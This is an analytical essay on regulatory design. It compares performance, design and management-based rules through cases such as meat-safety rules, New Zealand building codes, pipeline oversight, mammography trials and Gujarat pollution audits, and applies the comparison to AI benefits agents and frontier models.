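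Contamination mostly fell, though unevenly. The share of ground beef samples with Salmonella fell from 7.5 percent before the rule to 3.3 percent in 2000 and 1.1 percent in 2005. For broiler chickens it fell from 20 percent to 9.1 percent in 2000, then rose to 16.3 percent by 2005. The inspection service warns against comparing years, because weather, season and location affect the results.

Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, a US Department of Agriculture report, linked Salmonella results from 2000 to records of each plant's equipment, contracts and compliance with required tasks. They used a regression to estimate how much each contributed to reducing Salmonella. Process regulations accounted for about a third of the reduction, and actions that managers chose for themselves accounted for about two-thirds. The shares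 varied widely between plants, and in about a quarter of them process regulations accounted for at least half of the reduction.

The two-to-one result does not show that performance standards work better. "Process regulations" combines the sanitation tasks with the HACCP tasks, so it mixes a design standard with a management-based rule. Managers' own actions had several motives besides the Salmonella limit, and nearly half of the effect of these actions came through contracts with major customers or suppliers who feared for their reputations. Ollinger and Moore state that performance standards are "not a subject of this report". Their estimates also compare different plants in a single year, not the same plants before and after the rule.

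An earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality* (Ollinger, 2004), examined separately whether plants that neglected more of their sanitation tasks, or more of their HACCP tasks, had more Salmonella. Ollinger concluded that the flexible HACCP plans and pressure from buyers had a greater impact than the less flexible sanitation tasks. This is evidence for management-based rules over design standards, though a plant that neglects its plan may also be badly run in other ways.

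The Salmonella limit was at least simple to act on. Of about 2,050 plants tested up to 1999, roughly 100 failed the first round. After they changed their methods, 22 failed the second round and three failed the third, and the government suspended its inspections at those three. So few failures could mean the limit worked or was lax. For E. coli, according to May, regulators lacked the research to justify an enforceable limit, so inspectors check that plants carry out tests and do not penalise them for the results. The same factory can therefore have a performance standard for Salmonella and something closer to a management-based rule for E. coli, because the science on Salmonella is further along.

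### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand shows the risk of requiring results but hardly checking them. Its Building Act 1991 replaced a system that an official review had found inefficient and expensive to comply with. The new code set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders choose how to meet them. The local council or a private certifier could confirm that a building complied, but the Act did not require inspections during construction.

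Builders took up cheaper methods, including seamless wall panels and synthetic stucco. From the mid-1990s, water began getting into the buildings. As many as 18,000 homes were reportedly affected. Some large construction firms went into receivership, and owners sued their councils. Two official inquiries found that the code did not adequately cover keeping water out, and that councils and certifiers could not judge the new materials. Developers could choose a lenient council or certifier, which led to what May calls "a race to the bottom".

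Both inquiries nevertheless wanted to keep performance-based regulation, and May agrees. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver suspended use of the walls until Canada updated its code, and Americans brought class actions and tightened their model code. May concludes that the performance standard did not cause the leaks, and that poor accountability let them grow into a crisis.

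I find this only partly reassuring. May gives no count of leaking homes in Vancouver, so it is hard to say how much harm the prescriptive code prevented. May also links the weak checking to the New Zealand government's aims. It wanted a smaller state and lighter burdens on firms, so it did not invest in accountability. This cut compliance and enforcement costs together, and the remaining harm took several years to appear. A legislature that replaced caseworkers with an error cap and then paid nobody to count the errors would be making the same choice.

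### Pipelines and oil platforms

The National Academies' 2018 report covers industries in which a single failure can kill many people. Its committee examined how the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway regulate pipelines or offshore oil and gas. The committee had no controlled comparison. It concluded that general lists of advantages and disadvantages can mislead, because a rule's results depend on the problem, the industry and the regulator.

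American regulators apply all three types of rule to the same pipeline, each for a different danger. Steel pipes corrode, and passing a weak electric current through them prevents this almost anywhere, so a design standard requires every operator to do it. Pipes can also burst under too much pressure, so a performance standard sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and leaves the steel and wall thickness to the designer. Farmers and builders sometimes dig into pipes, and that risk depends on who lives and works nearby. A management-based rule therefore requires operators to write a damage prevention programme for their own locations, in addition to taking part in a "call before you dig" service.

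Enforcement differs greatly from one kind of rule to another. The American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they make over 20,000 inspections a year, or roughly 160 each. They can make that many because most of the rules fit on a checklist. Canada's pipeline regulator can take nearly a year to audit one operator's management system. Britain and Norway employ relatively large expert staffs to oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities between them.

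Regulated firms also need expertise. When the American pipeline regulator extended its management requirements to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to comply. The regulator eventually worked with small operators on a computer program that helps them write their plans. The program probably kept many of them within the law. But the regulator had asked each operator to write its own plan so that it would address the particular risks of its pipes, and a plan written with a standard program may do little to address them.

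### When each kind of rule fits

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to whether the government can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost, and whether the regulated firms operate in similar ways, with technology that changes slowly.

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Diverse firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Performance standard or design standard | Performance standard |
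| **Result costly to measure** | Design standard | Management-based rule |

Coglianese and Lazer expect performance standards to be generally more cost-effective where the regulator can measure the result at low cost. A design standard needs a remedy that the regulator has good reason to trust, such as applying an electric current to pipes to prevent corrosion. The hardest case is when the regulator can neither check the result nor say what every firm should do. It can still use a management-based rule, which requires firms to look for the risks and deal with them, since they know more about their own operations.

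These are tendencies, and Coglianese and Lazer say that an actual choice requires analysing the particular problem. They also say that for management-based rules, the regulator must be able to make firms plan seriously and then carry out their plans. Drafters sometimes leave out the requirement to carry out the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals makes firms write a plan for using less of them and have an authorised planner certify it, but doesn't require firms to follow it. The American meat rule requires plants to write a plan and follow it.

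#### Benefits decisions

Errors in benefits decisions are practical to measure because experts can recheck a sample of claims. Agencies under the same law do similar work, but their technology is far from stable. These conditions put the agent in the top right-hand corner of the table, where a performance standard fits best. Requiring a caseworker to review every claim would make sense only if that review could be trusted to reduce errors, but in experiments on human review, people often worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them.

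A rule that every refusal letter must explain how to appeal is a design standard. It works well because it costs little, suits every agency and lets an inspector check compliance in seconds. Decisions about hardship are harder to measure, so the legislature could use a management-based rule that requires the agency to make a plan for them, or it could leave them to caseworkers.

#### A coding agent inside a company

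Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its software and run the new version on its servers. The first question is whether the law needs a special rule for this. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether a human doing the same task would warrant regulation and, if not, whether the AI adds a new risk. If the agent maintains the booking page for the company's meeting rooms, the answer to both questions is probably no, because the company bears nearly all the loss when the page breaks.

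A management-based rule fits better when the agent can reach customers' medical records or the controls of a power station, because companies use coding agents in very different ways, the tools change constantly, and a serious leak is rare and may stay hidden for months. The rule could require the company to list what the agent can reach, work out how that access could harm outsiders, and act on what it finds. The legislature could add a design standard for any safeguard that works nearly everywhere, such as keeping backups that the agent cannot delete.

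The company's own managers can measure outcomes more easily than the government can, because they can see every crash, failed test and reversed change. They could sensibly set a performance standard for the agent, such as a maximum share of its changes that engineers later have to undo, even though a legislature could not enforce the same standard across thousands of companies.

#### A frontier model with rare catastrophic risks

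A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Suppose the fear is that such a model could help someone to build a biological weapon. The harm may never have happened, and its absence tells a regulator very little. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and years are independent, the probability of ten quiet years in a row is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰.

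Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only an annual risk above about 26 percent, because at any lower risk the chance of ten such years is more than 5 percent. Ruling out an annual risk above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the model would have changed long before then.

A regulator could instead limit how often the model gives dangerous help in tests, but Coglianese and Lazer say such a substitute must correlate well with the real harm. That is hard to establish without any catastrophes to compare it against. Liability is also a weak deterrent because the losses from a catastrophe can exceed what the responsible firm can pay, as the National Academies note. That leaves a management-based rule as the main instrument, perhaps with fixed requirements for a few well-understood precautions.

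A management-based rule is easier to enforce on frontier developers because there are few of them. Norway's offshore regulator sends teams of specialists into each operator's onshore control room to check that staff follow the approved plans. A government could afford to do the same with a handful of AI developers if it could hire the specialists. It could also copy the American offshore regulator, which collects reports of near misses in the hope of finding measurable events that predict disasters. If researchers found such events for AI, regulators could base a performance standard on them.

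### Management-based rules for AI, and the paperwork problem

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules for AI because, they argue, fixed rules require regulators to generalise across products. A regulator can set a design or a test when a class of products is fairly stable and causes known problems for known reasons. AI systems differ in their uses, internal structure and training data, and all of these keep changing. Even a rule that looks obviously right, such as a ban on using race as an input, can fail because a model may still discriminate by postcode. The ban may also stop developers from detecting that discrimination.

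Coglianese and Crum would therefore make firms find and manage their own risks. A firm would record what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it by trying to make it misbehave, monitor it in use, and open its records to regulators or outside auditors. The requirements would be stricter for systems with a worse record or more dangerous tasks. At the strictest level, the regulator would have to approve the firm's plan for managing risks. They would still allow fixed rules for specific dangers. For example, a chatbot might have to give a crisis line number to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

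The argument for management-based rules is weaker for a law about a single job, such as deciding benefit claims. The evidence that these rules reduce harm also comes from fields other than AI. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan for prevention, and foodborne illness fell after regulators introduced the food-safety rules known as HACCP. These results may not carry over to AI, because a meat plant's hazards change much more slowly than an AI developer's.

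Management-based rules also make assumptions about people. A duty to identify foreseeable risks works only if engineers can recognise the risks, have time to look for them, and can delay a profitable release when they find one. A drafter who replaces a clause that relies on caseworkers with one that requires a risk management plan is now making assumptions about managers, and should put the new clause through the same reading procedure.

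The usual objection to management-based rules is that they turn into paperwork. People in the offshore industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for documenting a safety system at length without much connection to what anyone does. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that firms may "go through the motions". According to the National Academies, research suggests that the effect of these rules can fade at some firms once managers have dealt with the easier problems. May describes a serious lapse in the meat industry under HACCP, in which a ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002 without inspectors taking action. The company then recalled 19 million pounds of meat after an E. coli outbreak.

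This objection is most serious where a management-based rule is most needed. Regulators choose such a rule because they cannot easily measure the result, so they also cannot easily tell when a plan that looks good has stopped working. Language models make this harder because a firm can use one to produce a long, plausible risk assessment in minutes.

Regulators can make the plan binding, as the meat rule does, and send people to watch the work as well as read the files. They can also use whatever partial measure of results exists. The Salmonella tests, for example, gave American meat inspectors some evidence of whether a HACCP plan was working. A law on benefits agents could similarly combine a risk plan with an error cap.

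A regulator of frontier AI developers has no equivalent of the Salmonella test for catastrophes, but it can test whether a developer follows its plan. Suppose the plan says that the safety team will halt a release if a model shows signs that it could help with a biological weapon. With the agreement of one or two senior managers, the regulator could give the team a simulated warning of this kind a week before a launch and see whether anyone stops the launch.

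## Defining an outcome that can be measured

If a law told a benefits agency to "keep wrong decisions below 2 percent", two honest auditors could disagree about whether it had complied. One might count every payment of the wrong amount while the other counted only wrong refusals, or one might average over a year and the other over a month. To prevent such disputes, the drafter has to specify the harm the rule addresses, the quantity used to measure it, the unit it is measured per, what it is compared against, the period, the groups covered, and who must prove compliance or breach.

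### The harm and its stand-in

Wrong refusals and wrong payments are different harms. If a rule caps only wrong refusals, the agency can comply by approving everyone. If one cap covers both, the agency can wrongly refuse more people as long as it overpays fewer. Setting a separate cap for each avoids these problems, and the same sample of rechecked claims can be used to measure both kinds of error.

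The final harm is usually too far from the agency's work to measure. When a tenant loses a home after a refusal, the landlord and a lost job may have contributed as much as the agent did. At a 2002 workshop reported by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, a participant coined the term "trans-performance standards" for rules that aim at an ultimate objective, such as water quality, instead of a narrower one, such as a limit on what a factory discharges. A regulator can more easily hold one firm to the narrower target, but needs to know how the discharge affects water quality. Participants warned that regulators sometimes understand these effects poorly.

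A bad stand-in for the intended outcome can do great damage even when the measured results look good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using past health spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm was accurate at the task its developers trained it to do, so an accuracy standard would not have caught the problem.

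Drafters can test a proxy measure by asking how the agency could improve the number without helping anyone. For example, complaints would fall if the agency hid the complaints form, and successful appeals would fall if it made appealing harder. The agency would find it harder to improve the results of an independent recheck without making better decisions.

### Child-resistant caps, air bags and tunnel vision

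A standard based on a good measure of one harm can still make something else worse. Coglianese calls this *tunnel vision*, and one of his examples in The Regulatory Review is medicine bottles. American regulators set a performance standard for child resistance, and companies met it with containers that adults also struggled to open. Many adults then left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to develop a standard that required containers to be both child-resistant and easy for adults to use.

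The regulator's own account of the original test is slightly more favorable. According to *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), a rule by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the 1970 law already required packaging "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The original test included adults as well as children. For a package to pass, at least 85 percent of 200 young children had to fail to open it in five minutes, and at least 80 percent had to fail after a demonstration and five more minutes. Of 100 adults, 90 had to open it and close it properly.

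But the adults in the test were aged 18 to 45 and had as long as five minutes to open a package. When researchers asked 800 people in the same age range about packages that had passed, between 22 and 64 percent found them difficult, depending on the type. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 232 had replaced a child-resistant cap with an ordinary one, and 59 percent of those gave difficulty as the reason. The law called for packages that resisted children and were not difficult for adults, but the test measured only whether adults could open them within the time limit.

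The CPSC changed the panel to 100 people aged 50 to 70, who must open the package within five minutes, then open and close it again within one minute. The CPSC first gave notice of the change in 1983, but most packaging did not have to comply until 1998. The old standard was still useful, since the CPSC (1995) estimated that the packaging law had saved as many as 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs.

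The first air bag test was flawed because it used crash dummies the size of an average adult man. Air bags that passed it put children and smaller adults at additional risk. The government later developed a more sophisticated test for "smart" air bags.

Drafters can correct tunnel vision by adding a measure for whatever the regulated party would find easiest to sacrifice, and by testing on the people most likely to suffer. The benefits agency could reduce its errors by having the agent demand six more documents from every claimant, but decisions would take longer and some eligible people would give up. A drafter who foresees this can add limits on the time to a decision and on the share of claims that people abandon.

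*Teaching to the test* is a different problem, in which a firm meets the standard without doing much to serve its purpose. Suppose the regulator publishes 500 sample claims and requires the agent to decide 98 percent of them correctly. The provider could tune the agent on those claims until it passed, without improving its decisions on real ones. This might be legal, unlike falsifying the results, which is a matter for enforcement. The regulator can fix the test by drawing claims at random from the agency's real work after the agent has decided them, so nobody knows in advance which ones will count. Coglianese also advises regulators to watch closely how an industry uses the flexibility it has.

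### Per what unit

An error rate depends heavily on what the drafter divides by. If the benefits agent takes 20 actions on each claim and gets one action in a thousand wrong, its error rate is 0.1 percent per action. If any wrong action spoils the claim, and the mistakes are independent, the rate per claim is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2 percent.

A provider could advertise the first figure and an opponent could cite the second, and both would be right. The provider could also easily improve the rate per action by adding harmless actions, such as checking the date twice. A rate per claim received is harder to manipulate, and it includes claims that the agent closes as incomplete without calling that a decision.

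Counting claims still treats a £5 mistake and a £5,000 mistake alike. The drafter could instead cap the money wrongly withheld for every £1,000 that claimants were due. This would give more weight to larger mistakes, but a few very large claims could decide the result, so auditors would need a bigger sample.

### Against what comparator

| Comparator | For the benefits agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
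| A fixed limit | Wrong decisions on no more than 2 percent of claims | Somebody has to justify the number |
| The average person | No more errors than the average caseworker makes | Tired and badly trained caseworkers lower the standard |
| A competent person | No more errors than a trained caseworker with enough time | Somebody has to define that caseworker and measure the errors |
| The previous system | No more errors than the office made before it bought the agent | The old system's faults become acceptable |

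A fixed limit is the simplest to enforce because the auditor measures only one thing. The other comparators need a second measurement, and its uncertainty adds to that of the first. If the comparator is the previous system, the agency must also measure that system before switching it off. Legislators may prefer to use a competent person as the comparator where people expect professional care, as British law does for self-driving cars.

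European law has so far not set a required accuracy rate. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare the level and the metrics they used. European standards work on accuracy also appears to offer metrics without thresholds. This is defensible, since no single error rate could suit both exam marking and border control, and engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide how many wrong refusals a society should accept. But somebody still has to decide, because a provider that declares 91 percent accuracy has met the duty to declare it, and a regulator who thinks that is too low has to argue from the word "appropriate". Gardhouse and colleagues add that accuracy, consistency and robustness, which the Act uses as proxies for performance, fit agents badly.

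### Two radiologists, or one and a machine

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI is a good model of how to test a form of human involvement against an outcome. Standard practice is double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. MASAI compared this with a system in which AI highlighted suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

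*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems, later excluding 19 from the analysis. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This rate is a much better measure of missed danger than how often two radiologists disagree.

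The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* to double reading, meaning not worse by more than 20 percent, a margin fixed in advance. To meet this standard, the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.20.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
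| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new system passed. The trial did not show that the system was better on this outcome, because the interval runs from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

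A law that required two radiologists for every mammogram would have forbidden the new system, while one that limited interval cancers would have allowed it once the trial had supplied the evidence. MASAI doesn't show that screening could do without radiologists, because a radiologist still read every mammogram in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, with a ratio of 0.98, but the outcome was the number of cancers detected rather than the number of interval cancers.

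Detection is a weaker stand-in because a system can raise the detection rate by finding cancers that would never have harmed anyone. In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 29 percent more cancers, while the fall in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been harmless, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

The margin is a value judgement that a legislature should make openly. At the Swedish rates, a 20 percent margin would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. Margins can also compound. If each new version of a benefits agent is allowed to be 20 percent worse than the one before, four replacements could double the error rate without any version failing its test. The drafter can prevent this by requiring every version to be compared with the original system.

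### How many cases it takes

Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, MASAI's result depended on fewer than 200 interval cancers. The number of cases a test needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is. The sum is the same as for quiet years without a catastrophe: an agent with a true error rate of *p* gets *n* cases in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the auditor needs enough clean cases to push that below 5 percent. This happens at about

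*n* = 3/*p*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Each failure that the test allows makes the required sample bigger.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 150 | 240 | 310 |
| 0.1 percent | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The auditor has to set the sample size, or a rule for extending it, before starting. Otherwise an agency could keep adding claims until the results happened to look good and then stop.

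The benefits agency could practically recheck 150 or even 3,000 claims, but it would need 30 years of claims to reach three million. Kalra and Paddock found the same obstacle for self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, which concludes that test driving alone cannot show that deaths are rare enough. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

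These calculations assume that nothing changes during the test. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls such assumptions "normally wrong" but finds the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones. The contributor also objects that the RAND calculation leaves out the engineering precautions that give people some confidence before the first mile is driven. A regulator may reasonably count such precautions as evidence, though they are harder to write into a limit.

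When the harm is too rare to count, the drafter can look for a more frequent event that tends to precede it, like the near misses that the American offshore regulator collects. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of nuclear power plants, where the number of shutdowns a year may reveal problems even though a shutdown is not itself dangerous. Regulators can also rely on simulations, but participants in the workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model in a way that makes its plans look safe.

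### Over what period, and for which groups

Measuring over a long period gives a bigger sample but can hide a short spike in errors. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits agent wrong on 20 percent of claims for one week, and it is wrong on 1 percent for the rest of the year. It makes 400 mistakes that week and 980 in the other weeks, so its annual error rate is 1.4 percent, well under the cap.

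A monthly cap of 2 percent would catch the bad week but also produce many false alarms. If auditors spread 3,000 rechecks evenly over the year, they do 250 a month, and an agency exactly at the limit would exceed five errors in many months by chance. It would be better to keep the annual cap and add an alarm for any month with ten or more errors. An agency at the limit would set off the alarm in only about 3 percent of months, while auditors would find about 14 errors on average in the month with the faulty update.

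Small groups have the same shortage of cases. If 5 percent of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 3,000 claims includes about 150 of theirs. That is just enough to show an error rate below 2 percent if the auditors find no mistakes, but too few if they find even one. The rule should therefore require extra sampling from any group it is meant to protect. But testing many groups increases the risk of falsely accusing an agency. If an agency is exactly at the limit for ten separate groups, and the auditor tests each at 95 percent confidence, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one group will appear to be over the limit. It is therefore safer to respond to a bad result for one group by drawing a larger sample than by imposing an immediate fine.

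Drafters may also feel pressure to leave out the people who are hardest to serve. The CPSC first proposed testing packages on people aged 60 to 75. Commenters asked it to drop those over 70 because the time they took varied so much, and the final panel stops at 70. This made the test more consistent, but it leaves out many of the people who probably struggle most with the packages.

### Who must prove it

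Coglianese lists the burden of proof among the features that make one performance standard differ from another. It can matter as much as the limit itself. Take a limit *L* of 2 percent and a sample *n* of 3,000 claims. At 95 percent confidence, the party with the burden of proof must get a result that differs from the limit by at least

1.645 × √(*L*(1 − *L*)/*n*) ≈ 0.42 percentage points.

If the agency must prove that it complies, its observed error rate has to be about 1.6 percent or less (47 errors). If the regulator must prove a breach, the observed rate has to be about 2.4 percent or more (roughly 73 errors). Between those rates, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

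How strict the cap is therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If the agency must prove that it met the cap, it needs a true error rate of about 1.3 percent to pass nine times out of ten. If the regulator must prove a violation, an agency with a true rate of 2.5 percent avoids a finding of violation about four times out of ten.

Quadrupling the sample to 12,000 claims would only halve the gap, moving the thresholds to about 1.8 and 2.2 percent. The gap is wider for small bodies. A council that rechecks 300 claims could prove compliance only if it found at most one error, while a regulator would need to find at least 11 to prove a breach.

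Makers of medicine packaging made a similar complaint in comments to the CPSC, saying that a package might need to work for 95 percent of adults to be sure of passing a test set at 90 percent. The arithmetic supports them. If 95 percent of all adults can use a package, it passes a test on 100 people about 99 percent of the time. If exactly 90 percent can, it passes only 58 percent of the time. A package that 85 percent can use, which ought to fail, passes about 10 percent of the time.

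The CPSC's staff proposed testing adults in panels of 100, adding panels until the result was clear or 400 people had been tested. Manufacturers objected to the expense, and the CPSC went back to a single panel for adults, but it adopted the idea for children. According to the trade association CHPA (2025), the current test starts with a panel of 50 children and adds panels of 50, up to 200 children in total, if the results are inconclusive. A benefits regulator could do the same, rechecking 1,000 claims first and adding more only if the agency was close to the limit.

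The burden of proof also affects an agency's incentive to keep good data. If the agency must prove compliance, it benefits from a larger sample and complete records, whereas small samples and incomplete records protect it if the regulator must prove a breach. Since the agency holds the logs, it should normally have to prove compliance before it may start or continue using an AI agent. For a fine, however, the regulator should have to prove the breach, out of fairness to the accused.

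### When the right answer is disputed or arrives late

All these calculations assume that the person rechecking a claim gets it right. Suppose the agent is wrong on 1 percent of claims, and so is the expert who rechecks them. Their mistakes will mostly fall on different claims, so they will disagree on about 2 percent. The agent will seem to have twice its true error rate, and the agency cannot prove compliance with a 2 percent cap.

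A second expert can fix most of this by reviewing only the disagreements, which would be about 60 files in a sample of 3,000. Neither expert should know which answer came from the agent, because people are easily swayed by a recommendation.

Some questions, such as whether an illness excuses a missed deadline, have no single right answer. If experts disagree with one another on 10 percent of hardship claims, a 2 percent cap on disagreement with an expert would be impossible to meet. The drafter can instead have three experts decide each sampled claim separately and count the agent's decision as wrong only if all three disagree with it. This test allows for reasonable disagreement, but it won't detect an agent that always picks the harshest answer that at least one of the three would accept. The regulator could detect that by comparing how often the agent and the experts excuse missed deadlines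 overall.

Other outcomes are clear but take too long to measure. Cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, and the UK National Screening Committee's *Experts discuss the challenges of using surrogate endpoints in cancer screening* (2025) explains that the committee needs evidence of fewer deaths before it recommends a programme. Trials to gather this evidence can take many years, so researchers look for an earlier outcome to stand in for deaths, called a *surrogate endpoint*.

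A trial of the Galleri blood test for cancer aimed to show a fall in late-stage cancers over three years. Its designers chose this goal partly to keep the trial short and affordable. The trial missed it, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that even success would have left valid doubts about what the result meant.

With AI, a late result may also concern a system that nobody uses any more. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI, enrolled its last women in December 2022, and had its main results published in January 2026. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but a higher share of top scores also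 changes which examinations get a second radiologist, and MASAI did not test that arrangement. England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), and its software may well change before it ends.

A benefits law can use a fast measure and a slow one together. Auditors would recheck a sample of claims every month, and again whenever the provider replaced the agent's underlying model. Once a year, researchers would count the refused claimants who had fallen behind on their rent. If arrears rose while the monthly error rate stayed low, the legislature would have reason to suspect that the rechecks were missing something, such as claims that people had abandoned before the agent decided them.

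## Checking compliance, and what it costs

Suppose the monthly rechecks cover 3,000 claims a year, and an expert who costs £40 an hour takes half an hour to decide each claim from scratch. The rechecks then take 1,500 hours and cost £60,000 a year. The original benefits rule is much cheaper to enforce, because an inspector can search the agency's database in a morning for decisions that no caseworker approved.

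### Why a step is cheaper to check than a result

A prescribed step usually leaves a record that an inspector can read with little expertise. A wrongly refused claim isn't recorded as wrong, so someone who knows the rules has to decide the claim again to find the error.

But the inspector will find 100,000 approvals whether the caseworkers read the files or just clicked through them. To find out whether the review was "meaningful", the inspector would have to watch caseworkers, plant errors or have experts re-decide some claims. That can easily cost as much as measuring the error rate, so the benefits rule is cheap to enforce only if the regulator trusts the records.

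One inexpensive check is to compare the number of reviews with the hours the agency paid caseworkers to do them. If it recorded 100,000 reviews but paid for only 2,000 hours, caseworkers averaged 72 seconds per claim. Payroll records are harder to fake than clicks because the tax authority and the caseworkers have their own copies. The comparison can show that reviews were too quick to be real, but it can't measure the quality of longer ones.

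### When it pays to comply

Checks deter a firm only if it expects a breach to cost more than it saves. A firm that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a contractor runs the benefits agent under a 2 percent cap on wrong decisions and could save £300,000 a year by letting the error rate rise to 2.5 percent. The regulator audits one contractor in five each year, and an audit of 3,000 claims proves a breach of this size about six times in ten. The probability of punishment is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the penalty has to exceed £300,000 / 0.12 = £2.5 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving.

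If the law limits the penalty to £1 million, the contractor can expect to lose £120,000 a year in penalties and still be £180,000 better off. The regulator could restore deterrence by auditing more than half of the contractors each year, but its audits would then cost at least two and a half times as much.

When a rule prescribes a step, the probability of detection depends on how the firm breaks the rule. The regulator will almost certainly notice missing approvals but will seldom notice that caseworkers approved claims without reading them. The cheapest way to break the benefits rule is therefore to record every approval without reading the claims.

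The condition leaves out other motives. A contractor may fear losing its next contract more than a fine, and many managers obey the law without calculating anything. Fines also work less well on public bodies, because taxpayers pay them. A benefits agency would probably worry more about losing permission to use its AI agent than about a fine.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

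Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the scheme with the board in a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. At a sample of plants that stayed under the old system, independent engineers measured the same pollutants soon after the auditors did. For particulates from boilers, the auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. The auditors put 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found 19 percent in that range.

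The low price of audits may help explain how this happened. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors probably took no samples, but a clerk at the pollution board could still have confirmed that those plants had submitted their audits on time.

For about half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

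- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

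Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a pollutant as within the limit. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with the 14 percent that the engineers found there.

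Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. When its inspectors found pollution less than 50 percent over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70 percent of the time. Honest audits raised the probability of detection for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced an expected penalty large enough to matter.

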